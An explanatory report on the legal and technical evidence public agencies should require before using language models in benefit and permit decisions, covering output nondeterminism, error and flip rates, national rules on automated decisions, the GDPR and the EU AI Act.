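# What evidence of robustness public administrations should demand before automating decisions with language models

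## Language models in official decisions and the duties that bind them

A language model is a computer system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Public agencies have begun to use them in individual cases, where the output can affect whether a person gets a benefit or a permit, or has to pay a fine. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers and Colorado's labour department built and tested to draft the questions officials send to people claiming unemployment benefit. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, Nevada's employment agency was preparing in March 2026 to go much further, with a Google-run tool that goes through the file of a benefit appeal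 and writes a ruling for an official to sign. An official decision about a person is automated if a computer system determines the outcome, formally or in practice, regardless of who signs the letter.

Agencies have automated decisions for decades, mostly with software in which programmers wrote out the eligibility rules. Such rules can be wrong, but an auditor can read them. A language model has no lines of code that state the eligibility rules. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) class it as a general-purpose system, which an outside supplier trains on a broad task and the agency then adapts to its own work, often with only written instructions. The agency cannot inspect the training, so it has to judge the system by its behaviour, and it may be tempted to rely on the supplier's general test scores instead of testing on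 its own cases. Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's MyCity chatbot as a warning. The city launched it to guide business owners through local regulations but had not tested it enough on those regulations, and it wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or sometimes a single character. As Pesch (2025) explains in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, the model is trained by repeatedly predicting the missing words in incomplete sentences, and training adjusts its internal numbers until the predictions improve. Given a claim file and an instruction, the finished model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a draft reads "the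 claim is", and the model gives "refused" 60% and "allowed" 40%. In a hundred runs on the same file, about forty would allow the claim. A setting called temperature widens or narrows the gap between these probabilities. At temperature 1 they stay at 60 to 40, and at 0.5 they become 69 to 31. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every run should give the same result.

In practice the runs can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the cause to the way servers process requests in batches. The batch size varies with the load (quoted in Willison, 2025), and a different batch size can change the rounding in the arithmetic enough to alter the model's choice between nearly tied options. An agency also cannot always set the temperature to 0. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026)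 reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered users no temperature control.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared processors, batch sizes and models, and found that a token's probability drifts negligibly when it is near 0 or 1 but significantly when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Longer answers are also more exposed, since each additional token is another chance to diverge. The claims most at risk of inconsistent decisions are therefore those where the model gives substantial probability to more than one outcome. An experienced official would often consider these claims close too, but that is not guaranteed.

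### One claim, from form to letter

A care-home worker who resigns and claims unemployment benefits might write on the form that she left for personal reasons, then add that there were too few staff on the night shift and that she had reported this twice. Her employer might reply that she quit without cause. In the American system that Magesh and colleagues describe, an official checks whether she earned enough in the relevant period and left through no fault of her own. If the two accounts conflict, the official sends follow-up questions before deciding. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge, and quality teams audit a random sample of decisions each quarter.

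A model can enter this process at almost any point.

| Step | What a model can do | What a mistake does to this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Extract dates, wages and reasons from forms and letters | The note about staffing never reaches the record |
| Summarising | Condense the file to a page | The page gives "personal reasons" and nothing else |
| Finding the rule | Retrieve the provisions that apply | The rule on resignation comes up without its exception for good cause |
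| Recommending | Propose an outcome with a short ground | The official starts from "refuse" |
| Deciding | Fix the outcome | The refusal takes effect and no money arrives |
| Drafting the letter | Write out the reasons | The letter gives a tidy ground that played no part in the outcome |

Colorado uses its model for the follow-up questions, between the second and third rows of the table. Nevada's model covers nearly the whole table. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director says his staff have fixed these faults. The contract with Google required a 90% success rate, measured by the share of rulings that state workers judged correct.

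### Why help at an early step can settle the outcome

The seemingly clerical tasks in the upper rows of the table need the same hard scrutiny as the one marked "deciding", because the official who decides on our care worker's claim may see only the summary. If the summary omits the staffing complaint, even a careful and fair-minded official will refuse her and will have no reason to look further.

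Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, call this a trompe-l'oeil, a painting that fools the eye, because a human formally takes the decision but the investigation has already fixed its content. The officer "pushing the final button" has neither the means nor the time to search the databases again by hand, and must do extra work to justify departing from the system's suggestion. Pesch locates the same problem at the drafting stage. A model that composes the whole text freely also determines the outcome, unlike one that only writes up an outcome determined by a separate component.

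The EU's highest court has reasoned in a similar way about credit scores. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German company calculated a woman's score and a lender refused her a loan. The company argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The referring court had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself the decision under data protection law. Otherwise, it reasoned, each party could point to the other and the person would lose the protection altogether. (Which statutes then permit or forbid the automation is a separate matter.)

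This kind of influence varies, so it needs to be measured. In Colorado's trial, eight officials drafted questions for historical claims, alternating between weeks with the model and weeks without it. All eight said they found it important to edit the model's drafts. Quality reviewers who did not know which questionnaires came from which weeks saw no difference on average, and the time saved was four seconds. The model lengthened the questionnaires from 3.8 questions to 4.3. The officials therefore seem to have stayed in charge. However, they worked without pressure from a backlog, and the trial ended at the drafting of questions, so it did not show how the claims would have been decided.

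### The three duties

Administrative law, which governs how public bodies must treat people, long predates language models. Its details vary by country, and the sources below are mostly European, but three duties recur.

**Legality** requires an agency to act within the law. For a benefit claim, that means finding the facts and applying the right provision to them. Pesch points to the EU principle of good administration, which obliges authorities to examine carefully all the relevant facts of an individual case, and to a German statute that obliges them to investigate on their own initiative. A system satisfies the duty of legality only if it takes into account every fact that the law makes relevant and reaches an outcome that the law permits in that case. More than one outcome may be lawful, because the law often leaves officials discretion.

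An agency that refuses a claim must tell the claimant why. The claimant needs the reasons to decide whether to appeal, and the court needs them to review the decision. EU law sets out the duty to give reasons in Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 41 binds only the EU's own bodies, but Galetta and Hofmann note that the Court of Justice applies much of its content to member states as general principles of law.

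Language models easily write fluent reasons, which makes compliance with the duty to give reasons hard to check. Galetta and Hofmann warn that software which reconstructs reasons from an output may produce grounds that differ from the "real" considerations behind it. An auditor therefore has to check whether the grounds in the letter produced the outcome, because even a clear, polite and legally sound letter can give grounds that did not.

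**Equal treatment** requires officials to decide like cases alike and different cases differently, unless there is an objective justification. Human officials do not reliably meet this standard. Magesh and colleagues use the term "benefits roulette" for systems in which the outcome may depend more on the official than on the facts. Their trial offers very weak evidence, from only two officials, that a model could help. Both said the model often showed them new topics, and reviewers rated the questionnaires they wrote with it much higher than those they wrote without it, which closed a gap with their colleagues.

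Uniformity can also do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. It applies equally to everyone, but it may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. The duty therefore raises the questions of whether another claimant with the same relevant facts would get the same outcome, regardless of name, language or phrasing, and whether a claimant whose facts differ in a way that matters would get a different one.

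### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Suppliers and officials tend to use the words "accuracy" and "consistency" loosely. The usual measure of accuracy is the error rate, which is the share of reference cases in which the system's outcome is legally wrong. Reference cases are cases whose outcomes qualified officials have already settled. Consistency is measured by the flip rate, the share of cases whose outcome changes across repeated runs or after legally irrelevant changes to the input.

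A robust system keeps giving the legally correct outcome when the same case is run again, or when the wording, the order of the documents, the model version or the applicant's behaviour varies. It also changes its outcome when a legally relevant fact changes.

A system that refuses everyone who resigned would show why the second half of that definition is needed. It would refuse the care worker's claim in each of a hundred runs, and would still refuse it if her statement were translated or her documents shuffled, so its flip rate would be zero. If 100 of 1,000 reference cases were resignations, 20 of those people had good cause and so a right to the benefit, and the system decided every other case correctly, its error rate would be 2%. Most agencies would be very pleased with that rate, but the system would be unlawfully refusing every claimant who resigned for good cause, in every run.

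*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), an analysis of US Labor Department audits, reports errors in 97.45% of the refusals that California issued in 2023 for insufficient earnings. In nearly three quarters of those errors, the refusal was right but the agency had mishandled the "alternative base period", a second and usually more recent period of earnings that it may have to consider when the first falls short. A check of outcomes alone would have missed most of these errors. The procedure mattered, because about a quarter of the refusals also had the wrong result.

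Models can also be consistently wrong. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested two models on 60 comparisons in which the stated preferences did not determine an answer. Neither model ever declined to answer, at temperature 1 or at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature, which reduces randomness in the output, does not correct an error that a model makes consistently.

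Robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested eight models on rule-bound institutional decisions and found that emotional framing barely changed the results. In an added set of immigration scenarios, the shift was 0.8 percentage points, within the 3-point margin they had set in advance. Yet models are well known to be sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. An agency that has shown that emotional appeals don't affect its system has learned little about how the system handles the same facts in a different order. A supplier's claim that a system is "robust" means little unless the supplier states which changes were tested.

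### An invented agency

The calculations in later sections use an invented agency with round figures. The agency decides 50,000 unemployment-benefit claims a year. Its auditors re-examine a random sample and find that officers were wrong in 6% of cases, which amounts to about 3,000 wrong decisions a year. The claimants include 2,500 people (5%) who write in a minority language.

The 6% error rate is not unfair to the agency. O'Rourke reports that over ten years between 9% and 19% of all refusals of unemployment benefit in the United States were improper. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the American one counts only refusals and the agency's counts every decision. An agency that is right about nearly all the claims it grants can still have a much worse record on those it refuses. Even so, such figures allow a language model to be judged against the record of a real office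 rather than against perfection.

Suppose a new system doubled the error rate for minority-language claimants, who make up 5% of the total, from 6% to 12% and left everyone else's unchanged. Another 150 people a year would get the wrong decision, but the agency's overall error rate would rise only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

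## Whether the law allows this decision to be automated

Finland's tax administration and its social insurance institution, Kela, had decided cases by computer for years before anyone settled whether the law allowed it. In 2019 the parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax administration lacked a sufficient legal basis, and in 2021 the chancellor of justice found the same of Kela (Vainio and Helin, *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*, 2023, a briefing from two Finnish ministries). A low error rate would not have given either agency that legal basis, so an official needs to find the legal authority for automating a decision before paying for any tests.

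### What national laws require

Countries' laws on automated decisions differ widely. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act lets one official, several officials or an automated procedure make a decision. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject, according to its Law Commission (2026), which the justice minister has asked to review the question. Estonia allows an automatic order only if a machine can verify the conditions for making it, as De Bellis reports in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*.

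Germany's general rule is section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An authority may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do once the facts are settled, for example how large a fine to impose. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to its view of whether a legal term fits the facts, as they do with examination marks. Section 35a does not itself grant permission, so the agency needs another provision that does. One example is Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices with no official involved, again only where there is no discretion.

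The case of the care worker who resigned over night-shift staffing shows a weakness in this wording. Whether she had "good cause" is a matter of judgement, but German courts review such terms in full, so the agency has no margin of assessment in the legal sense. Section 35a, read literally, would therefore not stop a machine from judging her reasons if another provision allowed it. But German social benefits come under a separate rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Her complaint about staffing looks like such a reason. Amendments printed by the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg also require an authority that uses automatic means to consider any relevant facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would miss.

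Finland's 2023 rules are stricter about the system. Under section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must also rest on processing rules that the authority drew up beforehand. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), the document by which the Finnish agency introduced automated statements on unemployment benefit, describes these as rules, written by a person, that set which variables matter, when an official has to step in and how the outcome is formed. They suit cases where the outcome follows unambiguously from the law and the facts, or where the law is open to interpretation but the authority has long decided that type of case in the same way.

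In that last kind of case, the authority exercises all its discretion when it writes the rule. Ferrari Zumbini calls this the anticipation of discretion in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, and argues that the old division between bound and discretionary decisions no longer works. She would divide decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones. Section 53e already allows a hybrid, in which an official judges whether the care worker had good cause and software then calculates what the worker is owed.

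An agency's written instructions to a language model resemble processing rules in one respect, since Vainio and Helin explain that authorities always document the rules in ordinary language. But programmers then turn the Finnish rules into code, which leaves nothing open when a claim arrives, whereas an instruction to "refuse if the claimant left without good cause" leaves the model to work out what good cause covers in each claim. Vainio and Helin say that the test of case-by-case consideration in practice rules out AI techniques that learn. The Finnish government reads the law in the same way. Oikeusministeriö's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) reports that in practice the current law is taken to exclude decisions by a more or less autonomous AI system. In the same document, the justice ministry set up a study of possible changes, to run until the end of 2027. The KEHA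 Centre uses only rule-based logic, and if a jobseeker volunteers a statement when given the chance to be heard, it goes to an official.

Section 53e covers only the decision that closes a case, so it does not prevent a Finnish agency from using a model to help an official make that decision.

Some governments want to loosen these limits. The Bavarian government's bill of July 2026, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2026), would permit AI and fully automatic decisions in general terms, without either of section 35a's conditions, though still subject to the constitution and EU law. An Austrian draft, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert* (Parlament Österreich), would let the highest competent authority list by regulation the matters suitable for full automation. It would require a system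 whose workings can be traced, a documented test phase, the power to stop the process at any time, and continuing checks. The campaign group epicenter.works objects that the draft does not take enough account of how fundamentally language models differ from rule-based systems in the way they work. It also points out in an annex that no statutory exclusion protects matters that are sensitive for fundamental rights. If such bills pass, whether a decision may legally be automated will depend less on what kind of decision it is, so the quality of the test phase will matter much more.

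### Does a model with fixed weights revise its own rules?

France allows administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm, within limits that its constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, set out in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If the person asks for a review, the agency may not decide it by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The agency must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the agency applied it to them. The court concluded that an agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

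In most deployed systems a language model's weights, its internal numbers, are frozen after training, so the model processes the last claim of the year with the same weights as the first. Such a model does not revise anything, so the French bar, read literally, does not apply to it. But an agency could lose that argument without noticing if the system saves its past decisions and retrieves them as examples for new ones, or if the supplier retrains the model on officials' corrections. The supplier might also replace the model without changing the product's name. In that case the supplier, not the model, has revised the rules, but the agency still has not validated them. The agency needs a fixed version and the right to approve every change.

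The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. The Conseil upheld the French law on the understanding that the algorithm applies rules and criteria the agency defined in advance. Nobody can read such criteria out of a model's weights, and the reasons the model gives for a decision may not be the real ones. So a model with fixed weights complies with the wording of the bar, but probably not with its purpose. A French agency would take a serious legal risk by letting one decide alone.

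### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a ban, which applies even if nobody complains. The ban has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. A public agency will nearly always need the law. It seldom decides under a contract, and consent means little from someone who needs the money. Finland's 2023 rules are meant to be such a law, and one of their safeguards is a free request to have the decision corrected, which a human must handle. (The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so an agency should check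 the wording in force.)

Saying that a model only recommends is a weak defence against Article 22, though many agencies expect it to keep them outside the article's scope. Under the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores (C-634/21), the test is whether whoever takes the final step "draws strongly" on the output. The argument is even simpler for an agency, because the same body produces the recommendation and issues the decision. Refusing a benefit plainly has legal effects, so the remaining question is whether the official made the decision or just passed it on.

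The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. A high rate of agreement cannot settle the matter by itself, since officials would also usually agree with a very good model, and an agency should compare it with the model's error rate. Suppose that 6% of the recommendations are wrong and officials depart from 1%. Even if every departure corrects a mistake, five out of six mistakes go through. That agency would struggle to persuade a court that its officials decide anything. (Whether review works in practice needs a test of its own.)

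It is less clear whether SCHUFA applies to a model that only summarises. A summary is not a score and may not point to any outcome. But if an official reads only the summary, the gap in protection that the Court wanted to close reopens. An agency can avoid the problem by getting a law that authorises the automation or by ensuring that the official actually reviews the case. Even with such a law, the agency would still have to test the model, because the Court held that the safeguards must include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of error.

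### Whether a machine-made letter is a decision at all

In 2014 an Australian tax officer typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter to a Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

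In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to rely on.

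Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that agencies increasingly use systems that reach outcomes without human thought and that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with them. He would have considered the circumstances in which the letter was produced and how it would appear to its recipient. In his view, an agency that sends an official letter in the ordinary course of its work should not be able to disown it later by pointing to what its officer was or was not thinking.

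An Australian agency has to plan for the majority's test, even though the dissent may seem the more natural view to anyone who has received an official letter.

The facts were narrow, since the error came from a template and no algorithm had assessed the case. But the majority's test has awkward results when applied to a language model. If the model writes the letter and an official sends it without forming a view, there may be no decision for a successful claimant to rely on or for a refused one to challenge. Austria's present law rests on a similar idea. According to the explanatory notes published by Parlament Österreich, it requires a human to approve each decision, so full automation there needs a new statute. Legislation can solve the problem by giving the machine's output legal force. Section 35a does this in Germany, and Australian social security law treats a decision made by an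 authorised computer program as the responsible official's own.

### Sorting decisions before testing

An agency can combine these rules into a procedure of four questions and apply it separately to each type of decision. Refusals and grants count as different types because a wrong refusal usually hurts the claimant more.

1. **Authority.** Does a legal provision allow this kind of system to make this kind of decision without an official?
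2. **Discretion.** Does the outcome follow from facts that can be checked (none), does someone have to judge whether a vague term fits (some), or may the agency choose between several lawful outcomes (wide)?
3. **Severity.** What would a wrong decision cost the person before anyone corrected it?
4. **Reversibility.** Would a successful challenge put the person back where they should have been, quickly and at no cost?

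An agency may fully automate a decision only if the law authorises it, the decision involves no discretion, any harm would be minor, and the decision is easy to reverse. A model may neither make nor recommend a decision if the law forbids automating it, or if officials have wide discretion and the decision could do severe, irreversible harm. The second prohibition is stricter than most statutes because qualified officials will often disagree where several outcomes are lawful, which leaves the agency without settled answers against which to test a recommendation. In all other cases, the agency may use a model if an official reviews its output and really makes the decision.

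Here are three decisions of the invented agency.

| | Grant after an undisputed layoff | Refusal after a resignation | Penalty for suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority for full automation | Yes, assumed here | No | No |
| Discretion | None | Some: "good cause" | Wide: intent and size of penalty |
| Severity | Low | High: no income | High: debt and a fraud record |
| Reversibility | Easy | Partial: back pay comes late | Poor |
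| Outcome | Allowed in full | Allowed with human review | Forbidden |

The layoff grant is easy to reverse only if the agency bears the cost of its own mistakes. If the agency reclaims money that people have already spent in good faith, its mistakes become more severe and the grant needs human review. Finnish law would allow the agency to automate the decision with a program built on processing rules, but not with a language model. The agency would lose little, because it doesn't need a language model to check an employer's confirmation and compare earnings with a threshold.

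The care worker's claim falls in the middle column. A model may propose an outcome, but an official has to read what she wrote about the night shift and decide whether it amounts to good cause. The AI Act also lists benefit eligibility as a high-risk use, which brings further duties.

In the fraud case, the agency might still want a model to compare payslips with the wages a claimant declared. It should ask the four questions about the penalty, not the payslip comparison. If the official who sets the penalty sees only the model's list of discrepancies, the model is helping to determine the outcome, and the agency should not use it for that comparison.

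## What the AI Act and comparable rules require on paper

An agency that may lawfully use a language model for a type of decision must still find out which documents and checks are required before the system goes live. In the EU, most of these requirements come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The official text of the changes is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is an unofficial version of the Act with the changes marked.

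The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the simplest case, a software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

### Which administrative uses are high-risk

Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's original recitals mention protection after job loss, so the care worker's claim for unemployment benefit falls within this point. Point 7 covers systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of the evidence. It also covers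 systems that assess whether someone who wants to enter the country poses a security, health or migration risk.

Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research the facts and the law and apply the law to a case. An appeals office inside an agency may not count as a judicial authority, but a European equivalent of Nevada's appeals tool would probably still be high-risk under point 5(a), because it evaluates eligibility.

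Many official decisions, including building permits and ordinary tax assessments, are not on the list. Legislators acknowledged in a recital to the July amendment that biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications can restrict people's rights. Administrative law still applies to decisions that are not listed, so a permit office needs much the same tests as a benefits agency, but it cannot rely on the Act to make a supplier document them.

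### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies to a system that does one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as copying dates from a payslip into a form
- improving something a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
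- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III lists

A supplier could describe nearly every step in the care worker's claim as preparatory, including the summary that may decide it. Article 6(3) can be read to allow this. Read literally, the exemption applies if a system meets any one of the four conditions, so a summary would qualify simply because it comes before the assessment. On a stricter reading, the system must also not materially influence the outcome, and a summary that omits the complaint about night-shift staffing plainly fails that test. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, and an agency should plan for it.

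The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Under the GDPR, profiling means automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A model that assesses from a claimant's file whether she is telling the truth is probably profiling her, even if its only output is a note to the official.

The provider decides whether to rely on the exemption. If it does, it must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market or into service and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. National authorities can demand the provider's reasoning, and an agency should also ask for it, because it may rest on assumptions about how officials work. If the provider assumed that officials would read the summary alongside the file, but the agency's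 officials read only the summary, the reasoning no longer holds.

### How an agency becomes the provider

Suppose an agency buys an office assistant built on a language model and marketed for drafting emails and searching documents. The agency then writes a standing instruction that tells the assistant to read each claim and propose whether to grant it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, and the rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. The agency therefore takes on the duties of a software manufacturer, perhaps without its legal department knowing.

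An agency can also meet the Act's basic definition of a provider, without Article 25, if it buys access to a model and builds its own claims tool, or pays a contractor to build one, and puts the tool into service under its own name. It remains a deployer only if it buys a system that someone else offers for this use and doesn't substantially modify it or put its own name on it. The intended purpose is whatever the supplier states in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so these are the documents to check first.

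A provider must write most of the documents in the table below, run a quality management system, register the AI system and keep the documentation for ten years. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and then sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. For benefits, asylum and justice, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider reviews its own quality system and technical documentation without any outside body. The CE marking on a benefits system is therefore the provider's own statement that the system complies, not evidence of an independent test.

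The July amendment gives some help to an agency that becomes a provider through Article 25. The original supplier must cooperate closely, which can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But these duties fall away if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use can leave the agency with all the duties of a provider and none of the information it needs to carry them out. An agency that finds such a sentence should choose another product. (An agency that builds its own high-risk system on a bought model needs a written agreement with the supplier on information and technical access.)

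### Which document answers which question

The provider produces the documents in the first seven rows of this table, and the deployer those in the last two.

| Article | Document | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Risk analysis, with test measures and thresholds set in advance | What can go wrong, and how much error did the provider decide to accept? |
| 10, data | Account of the training and test data, their origin and their gaps | Did the provider test on cases like ours, under our law? |
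| 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Description of the design and version, with dated and signed test reports | Who tested which version, and what did they find? |
| 12, logs | Automatic record of events while the system runs | Can we reconstruct what happened to one claim? |
| 13, instructions for use | Manual with the declared accuracy and known limits | When should we expect the system to fail? |
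| 14, human oversight | Description of the controls for the people who supervise the system | Can an official understand, reject and stop the output? |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Test results and declared levels | How often is the system wrong, and what makes it worse? |
| 26, deployer's duties | Named reviewers, monitoring records and stored logs | Who checks the output, and who suspends the system if it fails? |
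| 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | The agency's assessment of who may suffer harm and how | Which groups are at risk, and what happens if the harm occurs? |

An agency may receive less information than the table suggests. The technical documentation, which contains the signed test reports, is meant for the supervising authorities. Article 13 entitles a deployer only to the instructions for use. These must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity levels against which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect them. They must give results for particular groups only "when appropriate". An agency that wants the test reports, or results for claimants who write in a minority language, has to secure them in the contract.

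Article 10 is hard to apply to a language model's training data, because the company that trained the model seldom discloses all of the data and the agency could not check billions of pages. It is easier to apply to test data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The test data must also reflect the place and setting where the agency will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. American benefit claims, for example, would be a poor test for an agency that applies Austrian law.

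The AI Act's rules on logs are loose. Article 12 prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A benefits system could record that it processed a claim at 10:14 without storing the text it received, the model version or the answer. An auditor could not use such a log to check the decision. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, but an appeal can easily last longer.

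Article 26 also requires the agency to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the agency controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell claimants that it uses the system, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation in certain cases. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU database. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

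Surprisingly, Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to test the system on its own cases before putting it into use.

Article 27 does not fill the gap. Before first using a system, a public body must describe how and how often it will use it, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what the body will do if harm occurs. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Since the July amendment, it may reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment. The description is useful, but a diligent official could complete every section from the supplier's manual without testing the system on a single claim.

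### What Article 15 leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the part of the Act closest to robustness, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The article sets no numerical thresholds and does not define how to measure these properties. It leaves the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

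*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and notes that earlier work had paid little attention to them. The practical problem for an agency is that very different systems could all meet the wording.

Article 9 requires the provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it must choose the measure and the pass mark before it sees the results. The provider can't adjust the pass mark to fit the score, but it can choose a lenient one from the start. Suppose the invented agency's provider decides in advance to accept an error rate of up to 10%, then tests the system and finds 8%. The system passes, but on 50,000 claims a year it would produce 4,000 wrong decisions, against the officials' 3,000. The agency could argue that 8% is not "appropriate"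 for unemployment benefit, and it might well be right, but the Act contains no figure that would prove it.

The choice of measure matters as much as the minimum score. For example, the supplier of the imagined system that refuses everyone who resigned could truthfully declare an accuracy of 98%.

"Consistently" is ambiguous too. In Article 15 the word applies to the level of accuracy and robustness, which can stay steady while individual outcomes change. Suppose the agency runs all 50,000 claims twice. Each run produces 3,000 wrong decisions, an error rate of 6%, but 1,000 people who got a wrong decision in the first run get the right one in the second, and another 1,000 go from right to wrong. In total, 2,000 outcomes have changed, a flip rate of 4%, and for those people the result depended on chance. A supplier could call this system consistent under Article 15, even though an agency bound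 to treat like cases alike could not defend it.

### Standards and guidelines that are still missing

The legislators expected technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard (a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the Official Journal) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards are late, and the recitals of the July amendment cite this delay, and the delay in setting up national authorities, as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. If the standards do not arrive, the Commission may under certain conditions adopt "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

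Until then, a provider that has applied no harmonised standard must describe in detail in its technical documentation how it met each requirement, and that description is worth asking for. Even a finished standard will probably give more guidance on how to measure errors than on how many are acceptable, because an error rate that is tolerable for reminders about a missing form would be intolerable for asylum refusals.

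The Commission's guidance is late as well. The Act gave it until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, with practical examples. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for comment on 19 May. An agency should consult the final version, once there is one, before relying on the exemption for preparatory tasks. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines on compliance would follow. Under the amended Act, these must cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and the Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities when it writes them.

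### The dates, and what binds agencies meanwhile

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records. The dates that matter to agencies are now these:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to train staff in AI, which the amendment has since softened |
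| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of generated text, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

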